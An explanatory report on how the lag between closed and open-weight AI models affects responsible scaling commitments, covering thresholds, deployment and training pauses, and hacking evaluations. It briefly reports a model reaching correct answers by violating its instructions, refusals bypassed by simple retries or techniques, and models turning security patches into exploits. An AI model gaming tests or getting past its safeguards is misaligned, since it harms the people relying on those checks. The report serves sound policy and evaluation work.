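# How the Lag Between Open and Closed AI Models Affects Responsible Scaling Commitments

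## Scaling commitments and open-weight models

A scaling commitment is an AI developer's published promise to base how it trains, releases or protects its models on how dangerous they are. The developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If it finds any, it does not release the model until it has added protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies, and each binds only the company that adopted it.

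Suppose one of these companies finds that its new model could help a biology graduate produce a weapon capable of mass killing. It keeps the model on its own servers, screens prompts and answers, closes the accounts of people who try to get weapon instructions, and spends heavily on preventing theft of the model. A few months later, another developer releases an equally capable model for anyone to download. People the screening had stopped can now use that model instead.

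Something close to this has happened with hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made it available for download in November. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had both models attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they did about equally well on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

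Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. People can use a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, such as a chat site, but they can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the lag for hacking skills was four to seven months.

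In December 2026, the leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight field, and its developer, Moonshot, claims it rivals the top American models at coding (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro are also strong open-weight models, and all three are Chinese.

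### How a scaling commitment works

Biological weapons make the best worked example because nearly every company's policy covers them. METR, the non-profit evaluator that first proposed such policies, found them covered in eleven of the twelve it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a commitment calls for stronger protection. In the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic chose this threshold because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and because it saw no clear reason to expect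 defences to improve enough to compensate.

That version of the policy sets out the procedure in the most detail:

1. Anthropic checks whether a new model is different enough to need full testing. The trigger is either a jump in performance equivalent to four times the training compute (counting better algorithms as extra compute) or six months of accumulated improvements made after the initial training.
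2. Evaluators work out how an attacker would proceed and where the attacker would get stuck, then test whether the model could supply the missing help. They use versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers may steal the model or jailbreak it (trick it past its protections). They also forecast how much better the results could get before the next round of tests.
3. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence puts the model safely below the threshold. The burden of proof runs towards caution. If they cannot show that the model is below the line, the company treats it as being above.
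4. Above the line, the company must have a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One half covers use of the model: Anthropic must show that determined attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it can find and fix new jailbreaks quickly. The other half covers theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies, though not by state programmes that specifically target the company.
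5. If the protections are missing, Anthropic first looks for a stopgap of equal strength, such as blocking a whole category of answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, it withdraws the model from use or, where the gap is in security, deletes the weights. It also stops training any model of equal or greater capability until the security half is in place.

Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these measures only rarely, because a stopgap would usually be available. So halting was a last resort even in the stricter version of the policy.

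How open-weight models affect a capability threshold depends on the baseline it uses. Excerpts collected by METR show that OpenAI measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. Because both baselines are fixed, the release of a rival open-weight model does not bring a dangerous model back below the threshold. The ASL-3 test for safeguards instead concerns help that greatly increases an attacker's ability "relative to other available tools", a baseline that shifts as open-weight models improve. Read literally, the same imperfect safeguard could fail the test one year and pass it the next because attackers had gained access to equally good tools elsewhere.

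### From the 2023 promise to the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks at an acceptable level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies.

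The frameworks have a similar structure but differ in what they restrict. OpenAI's has two capability levels. At "High", it requires safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Google DeepMind organises its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, of which nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

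Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but under its policy, being unable to rule that out was enough. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security half of the protections to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. An open-weight release of an equally capable model also gives large numbers of people that access, and Anthropic cannot prevent it through safeguards on its own systems.

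Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.0, the rewrite published that month, Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on many developers, and that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

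The split between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations makes little difference so far at the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and expects these to meet the industry-wide standard too. That standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The plans and recommendations differ more for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, while it recommends that the industry have protection that would hold against well-funded teams, with security around the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

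The promise to pause became weaker. It now consists of clauses that depend on competitors' conduct and a statement that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic also has public goals, which it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (the bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such a goal can motivate real work, but missing it would not have stopped a release.

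Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met another of the policy's thresholds, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Company plans such as comprehensive logging of AI development and ambitious security research then applied, but meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

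### What releasing the weights gives up, and what it offers

Most of the protections in these policies depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Anthropic (2026) describes an example on its policy page, a design first published in 2024 as a plan for ASL-3. Access controls limit which users get which version. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, score each request and the answer as the model produces it. A slower system reviews traffic afterwards, using a model that takes little compute to flag suspicious exchanges for a stronger one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers.

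Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot see what they do with their copies, ban a user, fix a weakness that someone finds later, or take the model back. AISI describes these options as permanently lost at release, and the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can do little more than publish a warning.

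Developers train refusals into a model's weights, so the refusals remain when the weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can remove them by training the model further on examples of compliance. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for that reason. In its tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals without retraining the model, by trying again a few times. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 tests if its weights were public. A company that applied that standard honestly could hardly release an open-weight model above the weapons threshold.

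The hardware needed to run a large open-weight model rules out a casual user with a laptop but does little to stop a criminal group with a budget. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, that comes to about 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. But renting is cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, compared with roughly $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison.

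The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. An organisation can run the model without sending its data to the developer, and adapt it to its own work. No provider can alter or retire the organisation's copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to weights. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, particularly for organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company. Moonshot also removed hacking-related data from the new Kimi model's training before release, while it still had control of the model.

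### Safeguards, weight security and two kinds of pause

A scaling commitment can call for several measures, and an open-weight rival affects each differently. Safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and access controls, limit harmful use of a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. This is true of any one system, but an attacker can choose among systems. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, a closed developer's safeguards mainly stop people who do not think to switch or cannot manage it.

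Weight security protects models from theft. Developers cannot monitor or recall a stolen model, just as they cannot monitor or recall a downloaded one, so a successful theft cuts the lag to zero for the thief. The thief gains more the further the stolen model is ahead of the best open-weight model. Security therefore matters most for the newest models, and matters less for each model as open-weight developers catch up with it.

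A deployment pause delays the release of a model that already exists. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. During such a pause, the public cannot misuse the withheld model, and rivals cannot train on its answers. But rivals can continue their other work, and the model's lead over open-weight models shrinks every month. A pause also need not slow the company's own research. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could continue training once the ASL-3 security measures were in place, even if the safeguards for release were not.

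A training pause delays the development of a more capable model. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). The company may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress. Amodei presented the step as voluntary and said that no security incident had prompted it. Press reports did not clearly distinguish the training pause from a release pause. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a training pause in its text, despite its headline.

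*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open-weight models. Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Unlike a deployment pause, a training pause postpones dangers that arise inside the company before any release, such as a model sabotaging the research it is helping with, even if an open-weight rival is close behind.

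## What the open-closed lag measures

Whether a six-week delay is long depends on the lag one compares it with, and published figures for the lag rest on several definitions. The basic definition takes a fixed level of capability, c, such as a score on a test, and compares two dates:

lag at c = date an open-weight model first reaches c − date a closed model first reached c

If a closed model first scored 100 in January and an open-weight model first scored 100 in May, the lag at 100 is four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for 23 open-weight models, each the best open-weight model when it came out. Each lag applies to one capability level, which can be well below the closed frontier (the best closed model at the time). In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points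 higher on the same index.

### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the best closed model was as capable as the best open-weight model is now. Anyone with a list of scores and dates can measure it. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. This is a forecast, since the open-weight model that will match it is not out yet.

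The two are equal while open and closed models improve at the same steady pace, but differ when closed models jump ahead. In the invented timeline below, open-weight models gain four points every three months throughout. Closed models do the same until October, when one gains twelve points at once. The table leaves out later closed releases, which would not change the figures.

| Month | Closed model's score | Open-weight model's score | Backward-looking lag on release | Forward-looking lag on release |
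|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | | | 4 months |
| April | 104 | | | 4 months |
| May | | 100 | 4 months | |
| July | 108 | | | 4 months |
| August | | 104 | 4 months | |
| October | 120 | | | 10 months |
| November | | 108 | 4 months | |
| February | | 112 | 4 months | |
| May | | 116 | 7 months | |
| August | | 120 | 10 months | |

In November the backward-looking lag is still four months, although open-weight models need nine more months to match the October model. The release-day figures do not show the jump until the following May. A company that relied on the measured lag in October would expect an open-weight model to match the October model in February, six months too early. If open-weight developers sped up instead, a company using the same method would expect the match too late, which is the more dangerous mistake.

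Closed models made a jump like this in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its measured lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both lags for general ability in July, when Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's scale, which combines results from many benchmarks. Kimi K3 matched the level the American frontier had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Based on trend lines, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level about eleven months after its April launch, or a little under nine months at the pace of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers.

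Such forecasts are unreliable. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over eighteen benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

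### When the clock starts and stops

A closed model's capabilities reach the lab's own staff first, then sometimes selected partners, and then the public. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or possibly an earlier version of it, from 24 February 2026. Partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 9 June, the public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI.

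The end of the lag is just as ambiguous. It could be the day a developer publishes the weights, the day people can use the model without effective safeguards, or the day it runs on cheap hardware. Developers also often announce a model before they release its weights, so the announcement date can differ from the publication date. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested safety controls and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then published them.

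In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build complete, working cyberattacks without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. If they are right, the lag for this ability, measured to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, was about six months from staff access, under five from partner access and under three from public release.

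Safeguards hardly extended that time. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Attackers could need longer when a developer has kept dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they would have to train the missing ability back in.

Cost also added little delay for an attacker with some money. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. But at 320 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 is still too large for most home computers.

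For a misuse threshold, the lag should start when the public gets access to the closed model, because from then on its safeguards keep attackers from using the dangerous ability. The lag should end when attackers can get and afford an equally capable model that lacks working safeguards.

For a deployment pause, the relevant period runs from when the lab first has the model to when equally capable weights are published. After that, withholding the closed model no longer keeps the capability from anyone able to run the open-weight one. This period was about six months for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public roughly three and a half months into it. The time between partner access and availability without safeguards also matters to defenders, because they can use it to prepare.

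Most published estimates of the lag start at public release, because outsiders can rarely test a model before then. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its own estimate may be too low. A company should therefore expect that a deployment pause could be useful for somewhat longer than the published lag.

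### Months and capability points

Another way to measure the gap is the difference in capability on a given day. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the ECI. Those figures imply progress of two points a month. If that rate doubled, a four-month lag would equal 16 points, giving users of the best closed model twice the advantage. If the gap stayed at 8 points instead, the lag would shrink to two months.

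Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced by 6 points a year with older models and by 14 a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). A four-month lag equalled 2 points at the old pace and nearly 5 at the new one. The pace may have risen again. scaling01 gives Fable 5 a score of 160 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Fable 5.2 by November. That 14-point gain took about five months, compared with a year at the previous pace, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a new trend.

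A lag in months is more concrete when expressed as a difference in the length of task that models can handle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure of task length, which is the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and says the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. That ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time of task length, or 2^(4.4/5.5). With a doubling time of four months, which scaling01 uses for software work, the same lag would give a ratio of 2.1.

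Epoch AI's estimates of an 8-point gap and a four-month lag do not quite fit its estimated pace of 14 points a year, at which 8 points take about seven months. Much of the difference probably comes from a lenient matching rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

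For a capability threshold, the lag in months is more useful, because the threshold is a fixed level and it matters when an unguarded model crosses it. The gap in capability matters more when attackers and defenders use different models at the same time, such as when defenders have the best closed model and attackers the best open-weight one.

### Steps, averages and dangerous domains

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so measured progress comes in steps. Between open-weight releases, the backward-looking lag grows by a day every day, and it drops when a better open-weight model is released. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the same model 93 days behind on 3 December. In the invented timeline, the lag climbs from four months to seven between May and August, then falls back to four. It averages five and a half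 months, but measuring only on open-weight release days would give four.

A new model also rarely matches an old one's score exactly. If an open-weight model scores between two closed models, the lag is longer when counted from the weaker one than from the stronger one, which is why scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 is a range. The gap in points moves in steps too. Mozilla found a gap of 5 points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch AI's average of 8.

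The average lag is a poor basis for safety planning because individual lags vary widely. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. A company that counted on seven months of protection could get only four. A longer lag with a later model would not make up for that, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

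The lag in a dangerous domain can also be longer or shorter than the general one. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier, but similar in hacking to one released four months earlier. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates a general lag of four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking with GLM-5.3. The two organisations tested different models with different benchmarks, so these results may not conflict. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs attacks. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and seven on long simulated attacks, so even hacking is too broad a category for a single number.

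Developers' training choices contribute to these differences. For example, Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. The usual comparisons are even less informative about weapons thresholds. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, and scaling01 found no biology, chemistry or hacking tests among them.

### When frontier performance reaches home computers

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long frontier performance takes to reach a computer that an individual might own. Epoch considered models that fit in the memory of a single top gaming graphics card. For the newest card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, it put the limit at about 40 billion parameters. This assumes that the user compresses the model to roughly half a byte per parameter and leaves some memory free for the text it is processing.

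The best open-weight models of that size matched the overall frontier of six to twelve months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a general index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The 40-billion-parameter limit also assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, but some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens in their output alone. Longer text takes up more memory, and Epoch AI calculates that allowing for that much would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

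Epoch AI published scores in May 2026 that allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, which makes the lag about ten months, within the earlier range. This estimate relies on a single model with a wide margin of error, so it cannot show whether the lag for home computers is growing or shrinking.

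Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, seventy times Epoch AI's limit for a model that runs on a gaming card. An attacker who has only a gaming computer, or who wants to leave no record with a cloud provider, must wait for a much smaller model to catch up.

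## How long the lag is

Estimates of the lag since October 2025 range from two to ten months, and most fall between three and seven. Much of the spread comes from the choice of test and the rule for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one, so each estimate should be reported with its method.

### General ability

Two of the estimates use the ECI. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of the year. Because the second average covers only five months, compared with almost three years for the first, the extra month is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

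For its May estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day, then looked back for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It averaged the resulting lags, which gives a longer figure than counting only release days would. The scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the 8-point gap, which helps explain why a stricter matching rule lengthened the lag from four months to six.

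Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It puts old and new models on a common scale, unlike the company's Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. On the Progress Index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights became public in July 2024. Measured the same way, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November.

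On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 to Claude Fable 5.2's 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The three-month figure therefore depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models. With American open-weight models alone, the lag would be about six months.

Tests that developers cannot see give the longest general estimates. A 2026 comparison covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 130 days later, which is also the lag Raschka found for R1. From about 110 such measurements, the comparison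 estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The lag also varies by type of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research on the subject, gives a lag of about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning in September 2026. That figure comes from a test with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, on which AI scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

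### GLM-5.2 on six yardsticks

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several organisations tested it within weeks. Their results show how much a single model's lag depends on the measure used. Each lag below is the time from the closed model's release to GLM-5.2's.

| Yardstick | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months at most |
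| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI used 70 short tasks and gave each model five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks range from those a data analyst might manage to those that require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience, though only eight are at that top level. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

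The long attack has 32 steps and takes place on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has few simulated networks by comparison and because a stall could mean either that the model lacks the skill for the next step or that it cannot carry out a long plan.

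CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. The theory assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, which for overall ability came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On its charts, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points weaker would solve it about one time in eleven.

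A single ability score hides a lot of variation between tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On three mathematics tests, every model CAISI listed scored at least 95%, so those tests can no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

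CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly less capable than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag on that test was more than four months, at least twice what Z.ai's claim implies.

GLM-5.2 was still far behind the frontier, because closed models had jumped ahead in April. In CAISI's July results, it scored 21% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 57% for the closed model Mythos Preview. The test gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Uren (2026) wrote in late June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had closed the gap, but CAISI's results contradict this for hacking.

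### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 made it possible to check whether open-weight developers match a sudden jump in capability as quickly as they match steady progress. Whether an open-weight model counts as a match depends partly on which version of Mythos Preview it is compared with. AISI first tested Mythos Preview before its release, then received a newer version that did better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

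Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, did not match it. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, the leading closed models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

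*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing firm Irregular, shows a shorter lag for the same model. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first solved some of the attacks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to do so a few months later. On Irregular's hardest suite, which involves finding new flaws in real systems, Kimi K3 made progress but did not complete any of the tasks.

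The evidence on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published around the end of August, is mixed. According to Axios, Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, which would mean that open-weight developers caught up in under five months.

Barry's index is less favourable to GLM-5.3, placing it where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the model's release gives about February, before Mythos Preview was public. Counting back from Barry's estimate in mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's release. So on this index, GLM-5.3 either fell short of Mythos Preview or only just matched it. The two assessments are compatible, since a model can build a complete attack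 unaided and still succeed less often than another model.

High scores also need checking, because a score overstates the skill being tested if the model reached the right answer by a forbidden shortcut. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks but violate its instructions in separate tests.

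Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest match. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, a later model in the same series as Mythos Preview, on three new networks. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. Open-weight developers therefore took seven months to follow the jump in hacking ability, or just under five if GLM-5.3 counts. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months behind closed models released before the jump. This is only one case, but it gives no sign that a sudden advance lengthens the lag much.

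General ability followed a similar pattern. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would need about eleven months from April to match Mythos Preview's score on the ECI, where Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are about equal. By early November, seven months into that period, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. This suggests that the projection was too slow, but the comparison is not conclusive because the two indexes differ.

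### Why the estimates disagree

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Questions and answers can leak into a model's training data, known as contamination. Even without a leak, a developer can tune a model to the kinds of problem that well-known benchmarks contain. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public scores. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, moving from public to private tests added about four months to the lag.

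Part of that difference may have other causes. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised the scores of closed models and lengthened the apparent lag. People who run private tests also often send their questions to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep them, and these companies sometimes run open-weight models badly in ways that can be hard to spot.

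Weak elicitation has the same effect. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through the right instructions, tools and settings. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise for them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. To rule out hosting faults, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

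Both institutes gave models fixed budgets of tokens or messages, so their comparisons don't account for price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The gap was far larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. An attacker could therefore make two attempts with GLM-5.2, or more than forty with V4-Pro, for the price of one with the matching closed model. Where repeated attempts help, the lag is shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens.

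The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. It may be longer if unreleased models are included. CAISI also switches off closed models' outer safeguards when it tests their capabilities. This is the right way to compare what models can do, but the public gets less help with hacking from a closed model than its score suggests.

Small samples make the estimates noisier. AISI's July estimate rests on two open-weight models, and the joint estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early through a lucky score.

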